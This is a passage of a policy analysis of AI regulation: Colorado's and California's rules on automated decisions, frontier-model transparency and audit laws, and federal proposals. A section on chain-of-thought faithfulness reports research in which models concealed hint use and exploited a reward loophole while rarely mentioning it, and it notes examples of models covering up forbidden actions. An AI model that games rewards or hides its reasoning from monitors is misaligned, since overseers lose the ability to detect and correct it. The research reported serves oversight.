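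Under the strictest provision, a deployer breaks the law if it cannot accurately explain the principal reasons why a tool influenced an adverse decision. The Chamber called this an "explainability mandate" that would effectively ban any system unable to produce individual explanations. In 2022, the CFPB took much the same position as the provision in its guidance on credit models, which it later withdrew.

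The Chamber's legal argument is reasonable, because the provision requiring a description of the decision and the tool's role does not mention principal reasons. But the legislature also wrote that people should receive "meaningful and understandable information" about decisions, and told the attorney general to clarify the details. The statute's definition of human review also supports the attorney general's reading. It requires the reviewer to understand "the principal factors used to generate the output", so a deployer that offers such a review must be able to find out what those factors were.

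The draft also tries to get that information from developers, who should provide instructions, where appropriate, for determining the main factors behind an individual output. Byte Back (2026) notes that the draft extends duties to "midstream developers", companies that build someone else's model into their own product. These companies would have to collect the original developer's documentation and pass it on. The department asked the public who should explain a decision when a staffing agency runs the software and an employer relies on the result.

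The draft doesn't specify how to find the principal reasons, so two deployers using identical tools could give different ones. The word "accurately" gives the attorney general a basis for objecting to a bad explanation, but he would need someone who could test it.

The August draft also requires deployers to name each source of their data, such as a particular court or data broker, when an applicant asks. The Chamber wanted them to name only categories, arguing that companies might not know every source further up the chain and that names could reveal trade secrets. But an applicant told only that incorrect information came from "public records" would not know which office to contact. The Chamber's objection is stronger for sources that the deployer never dealt with, and in October the Chamber proposed that deployers name only whoever supplied the information to them directly.

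### What human review demands

Under the August draft, the reviewer should be someone who neither made the original decision nor works under the person who did, if feasible. The reviewer must have suitable training and protection from retaliation, and may not use automated decision-making technology to help with the review. The deployer must finish the review within 45 days and, where possible, suspend the adverse decision in the meantime.

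The Chamber wanted the department to remove the independence requirement and the ban on automated help. It argued that small firms may have only one person who knows the work, and that large firms would find fully manual review slow and expensive. It also described the statute as requiring only a trained reviewer with the authority to override the decision, but the statute's definition also requires the reviewer to consider the relevant evidence, avoid defaulting to the software's output, and have enough information to understand it.

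The Chamber's argument about automated help is stronger. A reviewer who uses software to find a missing document is not necessarily deferring to the tool that made the first decision. But a ban is simple to enforce, and without one an inspector would struggle to tell whether software was helping the reviewer or giving a second opinion that the reviewer always accepts.

One of the draft's examples is more lenient than the statute. A shop refuses a customer a store card, and the reviewer confirms the refusal after checking that the software worked properly and that her credit score was below the threshold, without examining the underlying evidence. This review would catch a technical fault, but it would not help a customer whose score was low because of somebody else's debt, unless she separately had the data corrected.

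Deployers have to offer review only where it is commercially reasonable. The draft would make them prove that a review is not commercially reasonable, and would presume that it is when the decision severely and irreversibly denies a basic human need, such as housing. The Chamber wanted a definition of basic human need and confirmation that a job does not automatically count as one. Employers are concerned about the number of reviews. A Colorado employer with as many applicants as NYU Langone would have to do more than 3,500 reviews a year if it had to review even 1 per cent of its rejections by hand.

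### Timing and the lawsuit

The draft rules are due to take effect on 1 January 2027, the same day as the Act. The Chamber asked for at least 12 months after the final rules are published, or for staged deadlines. Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window* reports that banks and technology companies also raised the tight timetable and possible conflicts with existing laws at the October hearing.

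The attorney general offered to focus first on "egregious and intentional violations". The Chamber replied that this promise was too vague and would not bind him later. The Chamber is right that companies cannot plan around an undefined promise, but they also have 60 days to fix most first breaches. An employer that sends a poor explanation in January would probably get a warning and time to improve it.

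The court order in xAI's case may give companies more time. It also covers any replacement law passed in the 2026 session, and bars enforcement for violations that occur up to 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request for a preliminary injunction. If the court ruled on 1 March 2027, for example, the attorney general could not later penalise a company for failing to explain decisions in January. *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026) reported on 8 October that the case was continuing and enforcement remained suspended. The attorney general's office closed the comment period after the October hearing and must adopt final rules by 1 January, regardless of the court's ruling.

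### California's narrower rules

California's rules on automated decisions also take effect on 1 January 2027. They give people more rights than Colorado's, but over far fewer decisions. Zweifel-Keegan (2026) explains in *A view from DC* that they cover only tools that replace or substantially replace human decision-making. They don't cover a tool if a person knows how to interpret its output, analyses it along with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision.

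The California Privacy Protection Agency started with a broader definition in its formal proposal of November 2024, which also included tools that "substantially facilitate" human decisions, such as a score that a manager uses as a key factor. Businesses objected, and Governor Gavin Newsom urged the agency to limit the rules. In 2025 the agency removed those tools from the definition, took insurance and criminal justice off the list of decisions, and dropped planned duties on behavioural advertising. New York City had narrowed its definition in a similar way.

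If an employer uses software to rank job applicants, but a recruiter studies the ranking and the CVs and can overrule the software, California's rules do not apply. Colorado's probably do if the ranking affected who got an interview. The employer might be able to argue otherwise under Standard 2, which covers knowledge, independent analysis and authority, much like California's test. The industry therefore got part of what CCIA had asked for, even though the Colorado legislature had chosen a broader definition.

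California also excludes smaller businesses unless they handle or sell a lot of personal data, whereas Colorado's Act applies to organisations of any size, including non-profits. Businesses covered by the California rules must tell people in advance how the tool works and what happens if they opt out. People can later ask how the tool processed their information and what output it produced. With some exceptions, the business must also offer a way to opt out or a human appeal.

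Under Colorado's new Act, people receive an explanation without having to request it, but only after an adverse decision. This is probably more useful than an explanation they must request if they did not know that software had assessed them. The Act gives them no right to opt out beforehand, although Colorado's separate privacy law does in some cases.

### Why the duty to explain survived

One possible reason is that explanations cost companies little. A company can reuse one template for thousands of rejections, whereas an impact assessment needs staff who understand the system and have time to investigate it. The new statute fits this theory quite well, because it lets companies satisfy the notice duty with a public posting, drops the requirement to give the principal reasons for a decision, and limits human review, the most labour-intensive right, to what is commercially reasonable.

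Nobody has shown what the duties cost. The Chamber complained that the department had published no quantitative analysis of the draft rules, and its objections suggest that accurate individual reasons would be expensive for some systems. If so, the legislature kept the explanation duties that are cheap to meet, and the attorney general is trying to restore the rest.

Legislators may instead have kept the duties that people can use themselves. A rental applicant who learns that a landlord relied on her rental history can ask for the record, correct it and request a review, but she could not have done much with a risk programme in the landlord's files. This explains why the surviving rights complement each other, but it gives too little weight to the duties the legislature removed. An impact assessment might have led the landlord to fix a faulty tool before it rejected her, without any action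 on her part.

Cost also doesn't explain why the replacement law dropped some inexpensive duties. The 2024 Act required companies to publish a summary of their high-risk systems and to report any discrimination they discovered to the attorney general. Neither duty would have taken much work compared with answering every rejected applicant, but both could have exposed a company to questions about all its decisions at once, which an individual explanation rarely does. A rejected tenant can learn from her letter that her rental history counted against her, but not whether the same software rejects black applicants twice as often as white ones.

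## Transparency and audit duties for developers of the most capable models

Laws on the most capable AI models, often called frontier models, focus on the company that built the model, whereas Colorado's law focuses on decisions about a person, such as rejecting a rental application. The developer of a frontier model cannot list in advance the decisions the model will influence, because the same model may draft contracts for a law firm and answer a student's chemistry questions.

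The harms that concern legislators are also different. An earlier text of Illinois's new *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* defines catastrophic risk partly as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people. Victims of a biological attack would not receive a refusal letter, as a rejected applicant might, and an explanation of what a chatbot told the attacker would come too late to help them.

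Before release, the developer is usually the only party that can test a model thoroughly and fix it for everyone. A bank that rents the model has neither the means nor much reason to check whether it could help someone make a pathogen. These laws therefore make developers account to state officials or the European Commission for their testing and safeguards, but they offer nothing to the woman who was refused a loan.

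### From a vetoed bill to four sets of rules

California's legislature passed the first major bill of this kind, SB 1047, in August 2024. It covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10^26 calculations. Developers would have had to take reasonable care to prevent critical harms, such as mass casualties, and be able to shut a model down. From 2026 they would also have needed a yearly independent audit.

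OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill. Anthropic criticised an early version but wrote that the benefits of the amended one probably outweighed its costs, and Elon Musk, the founder of xAI, supported it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He objected that it focused on the largest and most expensive models, whether or not anyone used them in high-risk settings, and that it could give the public a false sense of security. The NTIA's commenters had also disagreed about whether to measure risk by capability or by use.

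A year later Newsom signed a narrower bill, SB 53, which also determines which models it covers by the computing power used to train them. It imposes no general duty of reasonable care. An earlier draft would have required independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement before the final vote. Anthropic endorsed SB 53. OpenAI asked Newsom to let companies comply by following equivalent federal or European commitments.

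New York's RAISE Act changed in a similar way. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that dropped the ban and brought the text close to California's. OpenAI and Anthropic both welcomed the result, but Leading the Future, a political fund whose donors included OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, campaigned against the bill's sponsor, Alex Bores.

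The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way to comply with binding duties in the AI Act. Its safety chapter applies only to the most capable models. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral signed the whole code, while xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta declined to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. Meta still has to comply with the Act itself.

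| Instrument | What the developer publishes | What officials receive | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California (vetoed 2024) | Redacted safety protocol and audit report | Unredacted versions; incident reports within 72 hours | A yearly independent auditor; the attorney general |
| SB 53, California (in force since January 2026) | A safety framework; a report on each new model | Summaries of risks from the developer's own use of its models; incident reports, usually within 15 days | The attorney general; no compulsory outside audit |
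| RAISE Act, New York (from January 2027) | Much the same as in California | Incident reports within 72 hours | A new office in the state's financial regulator; the attorney general |
| Illinois law (from January 2027; audits from 2028) | Much the same, plus the results of each audit | Incident reports within 72 hours | A yearly independent auditor; the attorney general |
| EU code of practice (2025) | Summaries of safety documents where necessary; the Act itself requires a summary of training data | Full safety framework and model reports; technical documentation on request | The Commission's AI Office; outside evaluators, with exceptions |

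The EU code exempts a developer from using outside evaluators if its model is at least as safe as one it has already assessed, or if it looked for qualified evaluators and found none. The second exception makes sense while the profession is small, but it gives developers little reason to help the profession grow.

*Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes an emerging consensus on requiring developers to write and publish safety frameworks. This goes beyond agreement on a principle, because a company that publishes nothing under such a requirement breaks the law. But the company still decides much of what its framework commits it to.

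### What an Illinois audit checks

On 6 July 2026, Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed the first state law requiring developers of the most capable models to hire an independent auditor every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The law takes effect in January 2027, but large developers have until January 2028 to start the audits and adopt a safety framework, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the law as a move from disclosure, the approach in California and New York, to verification.

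The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026), which welcomes the law, explains that audits must confirm that developers comply with "their own standards". This fixes one weakness of the published AI principles, which a company could ignore without consequences. But it rewards modest promises. A developer that promises to have outside experts test every new model for help with biological weapons fails its audit if it skips the test once, while a developer that promises only to consider such tests can pass without running any, as long as it considers them.

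California's law limits this problem a little. It requires a framework to cover certain subjects, including how the developer decides that a risk has become catastrophic and how it protects the model from theft. A developer that makes a material change to its framework must publish the new version and the reasons for the change within 30 days. Critics can then see when a developer has weakened a promise, but the law doesn't stop developers from doing so.

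Illinois will fine companies up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to JURIST's *Illinois governor enacts legislation holding AI companies accountable for safety risks* (2026). California's heaviest duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. For a company at that threshold, Illinois's $1 million fine would be 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue, and for the largest developers far less. The EU can fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. In the United States, the publicity from a failed audit would probably hurt a developer more than the fine.

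Particle News' *Illinois passes bill requiring annual third-party audits of frontier AI* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic supported the Illinois bill, while trade groups objected to it over liability, missing standards and the effects on open-source models. SB 1047, which OpenAI opposed in 2024, also required yearly audits, so the audits were probably not OpenAI's main objection. SB 1047 would have let the state argue that a developer had been careless even if it had kept all its promises, whereas a developer under the Illinois bill largely sets the standard for its own audit.

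Lawyers disagree about whether the three state laws amount to one standard. Levi and colleagues call them part of "an emerging patchwork", while Davis Wright Tremaine thinks they have in effect created a national standard. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) supports the second view because it finds the three laws very similar apart from the Illinois audit. Dougherty (2026) reported that legislators estimated the three states account for about 40 per cent of the US AI market, so few large developers could avoid all three. A developer also trains one model for the whole country, so an audit for Illinois would reveal much about the model customers in Texas use.

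### How much developers disclose

Researchers at Stanford and elsewhere have measured developers' disclosures since 2023. Their latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), scores 13 companies on a 100-point scale for what they reveal about their flagship models, including training data, testing, risk mitigation and what happens after release. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025.

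The companies fell into three groups, with average transparency scores of about 75, 35 and 15, according to Stanford University (2025). IBM scored highest with 95, while xAI and the image company Midjourney scored lowest with 14 each. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* reports that Meta's score fell from 60 to 31.

Part of the fall may come from changes in the index. In 2025 the researchers revised its indicators for the first time, adding some on how companies acquire data and monitor their models. They also began scoring Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI. A company that disclosed as much as before could have lost points, and low scores from the new companies could have reduced the average. It is easier to establish that disclosure is low than how much it has declined. IBM's score makes it hard for other companies to argue that nobody could meet the criteria.

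Stanford HAI concludes that disclosure depends mostly on how much each company cares about it, not on industry-wide incentives. Customers may also have some influence. In Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, the four companies selling mainly to other businesses scored about five times as many points for transparency about the inputs to their models as the other nine. A business can refuse to buy a model until it gets the documentation it wants, which an individual user can hardly do. With only four such companies, though, one or two unusually open ones could explain much of the gap.

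Companies disclosed least about their training data, the computing power they used for training, and how people use their models and with what effect. The new state laws on frontier models focus on catastrophic risk and barely cover these subjects, so a developer could comply fully with SB 53 and still score badly. The EU requires a public summary of training data, and a separate California statute, AB 2013, requires one for generative AI. But none of these laws requires companies to publish how often people ask their models for medical advice, which outsiders would need to know to work out how often the models give bad advice.

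The index came out in December 2025, a month before SB 53 took effect, so it does not show whether the law has made developers more open. It also measures whether a company discloses something, not whether the disclosure is true. Illinois's auditors may help verify disclosures, at least those about safety.

### Does a model's written reasoning explain its answer?

Many large language models now write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This reasoning is useful as an explanation only if it is faithful, meaning that it reflects how the model reached its answer. It appears to offer the explanation that credit models lack, because a user or an auditor can read it without special techniques and, unlike a feature attribution, it seems to come from the model itself.

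Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether models' written reasoning reveals what influenced their answers in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They gave models multiple-choice questions, first without a hint and then with one, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a particular answer, or the answer hidden in the question's metadata. If a model changed its answer to match the hint, the hint had almost certainly influenced it. They then checked whether the written reasoning mentioned the hint.

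Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then Anthropic's newest model, mentioned the hint in only 25 per cent of these cases, and DeepSeek's R1 in 39 per cent. In the other cases, the models typically gave a plausible argument for the hinted answer. The unfaithful accounts were longer on average than the faithful ones, so readers cannot take detail as a sign of honesty.

In a second experiment, the researchers trained models in settings where a deliberate loophole gave full marks for wrong answers. The models learned to exploit the loophole almost every time, but in five of the six settings they mentioned it in their reasoning less than 2 per cent of the time. This result matters more for safety than the first, because an overseer reading the reasoning would have missed behaviour that training had made routine.

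Chen and colleagues acknowledged that their questions did not require written reasoning. A model can copy an answer from metadata without mentioning it, but doing a long calculation without writing out the steps is much harder. The written reasoning might therefore reveal more of what the model is doing on difficult tasks. An overseer looking for signs of an attack also does not need a complete explanation.

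Results from 2026 weaken this defence. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Anthropic models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI reported that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Lindsey (2026) cites both findings in *Interpretability team priorities update*, a statement of the Anthropic team's plans. Given these findings, a developer cannot assume a check that worked on last year's model will work on the next one. The findings do not show that the newer models conceal more on purpose.

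Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, uses the term monitorability for how well people can tell what a system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence. Monitorability is a more modest aim than explainability, since a monitor might stop an AI agent from deleting a company's records even if nobody learns why the agent tried to. The institute's *Technical primer* (2026) warns that researchers poorly understand the limits of many monitoring techniques, and that some of the most useful ones could degrade as AI develops.

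### What interpretability can support

Interpretability researchers instead look inside the model and study its activations, the numbers it calculates on the way to its output. Anthropic's team long hoped to break these down into understandable parts and fully describe how the parts work together. Lindsey writes that the team's priorities have shifted substantially over the past year, towards work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. A complete account has proved difficult, and translating some of the model's internal activity into text looks more practical.

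Anthropic already uses such tools in monitors for the models it runs for customers, but the team does not consider them reliable enough to be the main defence. The tools also help investigators find out why a model misbehaved, such as what it was "thinking" when it acted or what in its situation led it to do so. Lindsey's examples of misbehaviour are cyberattacks on real people and systems, and attempts to cover up forbidden actions.

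Google DeepMind's interpretability team had made a similar change a year earlier. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Nanda, Engels and colleagues describe moving from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems on which they can measure progress. Two leading teams have now scaled back the same ambition, which is good evidence that nobody will fully explain a frontier model soon. Both teams expect the narrower work to be more useful, so the change doesn't mean that the field has failed.

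An explanation of an incident could support accountability in a way that a safety framework cannot. If a model attacked somebody's website, a regulator would want to know whether the developer could have foreseen it. But the developer usually owns the model, the tools and the records. Bordt and colleagues' warning about lenders applies here too, because a developer that may face penalties has a stake in which explanation it finds. An outside investigator would need access to the model's internals to check that explanation, and companies have resisted giving auditors that much access since at least the NTIA's inquiry.

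None of the five instruments requires a developer to be able to explain why its model gave a particular answer. A strict requirement to do so would currently ban every frontier model. In 2023 Anthropic thought it was too early for laws requiring interpretable models, and legislators have in effect agreed.

A duty to explain can still arise when somebody uses the model for an important decision. If a bank builds a large language model into its lending system, American credit law still requires it to give refused applicants its reasons. In the EU, Article 13 of the AI Act will apply to the maker of the lending system. The developer of the underlying model must give the system's maker documentation of what the model can and cannot do, but that is unlikely to explain a particular refusal. The duty to explain thus falls on companies that know less about the model than its developer does, and even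 the developer cannot fully explain it.

### Voluntary audits and secret tests in Washington

The federal government has no statute like those of the three states, and President Trump's December 2025 order opposed state AI laws. Federal officials have relied on voluntary arrangements, though companies may not be entirely free to refuse them.

In June 2026 an executive order called for a voluntary framework under which developers would give the government access to their top models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaimed any licensing requirement, but on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare (2026) called the result a licensing system in practice.

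In early November the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework, according to The Information (2026). Developers answer to a body with real power, but outsiders cannot see what it asks for or whether it treats companies equally. A company that loses a month of sales cannot easily show that a competitor passed with the same test results.

A separate agreement, the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", covers audits. Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI, signed it on 29 September, as Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign. The companies that signed promised internal controls, an independent external auditor to assess them, and a board committee to evaluate the auditor's reports.

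*Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that Trump praised the companies' "self-policing" and called the accord "morally binding". According to the text, it may later make sense to write these steps into law. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was more cautious and said that how to address the risks was "still under discussion".

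The accord contained no dates, but the White House published some in December. In *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, Stan (2026) reports that each company has agreed that by 31 December 2026 it will hire an external auditor, form an internal team to monitor model safety, and announce a timetable for technical controls. Each company will have minimum internal standards for those controls by 31 January 2027 and aims to convene its board committee by then.

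The auditors will therefore arrive up to a month before the standards they are supposed to check. That could be useful if the companies let them comment on the drafts. But the auditors have no deadline for finishing, and a company that misses a deadline breaks no law. The commitments are still easier to check than most AI principles, because each company has committed to a specific step, hiring an auditor by New Year's Day.

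### Three bills in Congress

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft called the Great American AI Act. It included a three-year ban on state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) reported that groups representing industry, civil society and labour opposed the draft. In July, the two sponsors introduced part of the draft as the FRONTIER Act. Obernolte's office presented the act as a risk-based national framework in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026).

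By December Congress had three serious proposals, which Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compare in *The strongest AI bills yet*. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws, and Hashim and colleagues call this a remarkable shift.

| Proposal | Who evaluates models | Main rule | Sponsors |
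|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent verification organisations | No binding federal safety standards | Trahan; Obernolte is no longer formally on the bill |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | Government approval before release | Senator Adam Schiff, a Democrat |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Government safety standards, which apply before internal use as well as release | Two Democrats and one Republican in the House |

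The SAFE AI Act would go furthest. It would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties, so an injured person would not have to rely on a regulator. It would also let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation limit how fast companies increase their models' capabilities, and require "specified levels of meaningful human oversight". None of the three, as Hashim and colleagues describe them, would require a model to be explainable. But if oversight requires monitoring, the oversight clause might let the Center demand evidence that monitoring works.

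Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to start, which Hashim and colleagues consider its biggest problem. A more immediate problem for all three proposals is that the current Congress ends in early January 2027, and any bill not passed by then must be reintroduced.

### The case for and against binding audits

Supporters of binding audits argue that developers' own reports about their models are not enough. A company under pressure to release a model has a reason to interpret doubtful test results generously, and customers cannot repeat the tests. Nicholas Garcia of the consumer group Public Knowledge wrote that frontier AI "needs real rules, not voluntary guardrails" in an analysis quoted in the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Public Knowledge Calls the FRONTIER Act “the best proposal (so far)”*. Companies can also drop voluntary promises, as Google did when it rewrote its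 principles in 2025.

The objection that audits overburden small firms, which the Chamber of Commerce and others raised in 2023, is weaker here. The state laws reserve their heaviest duties for very large developers, for which even an audit costing several million dollars would be a minor expense. The concern about open-source models is harder to dismiss. A developer that publishes its model's weights, the numbers that make up the model, cannot monitor what others do with it or withdraw it after a bad audit. If auditors treat this lack of control as a failure, audits might discourage open release, which some people would consider a benefit and others a serious loss to research.

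Opponents' best argument is that there is no agreed way to audit a frontier model. New York City's auditors had a formula, the impact ratio, and still produced reports that researchers could hardly compare. No similar formula measures how close a model comes to helping someone build a weapon. An auditor can confirm that a company ran the test it promised but may have little basis for saying the test was good enough. A clean report could reassure the public more than it should, which was also Newsom's worry about SB 1047.

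In a statement published by Capitol Releases, Andrew Freedman, who runs the organisation Fathom, says detailed rules would go out of date. He prefers a competitive market of independent verifiers "accountable for real-world outcomes". Competition could encourage better methods. But a developer that chooses and pays its verifier may prefer a lenient one, and because disasters are rare, that verifier could approve careless companies for ten years before an accident exposed it.

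The SAFE AI Act would avoid that conflict by using government evaluators, provided the government can hire enough of them when they could earn much more at the companies they inspect. A cheaper remedy would be for a regulator to assign the auditor and the developer to pay. Illinois did not do this, but its first audits are not due to begin until 2028, so legislators have time to change who chooses the auditor.
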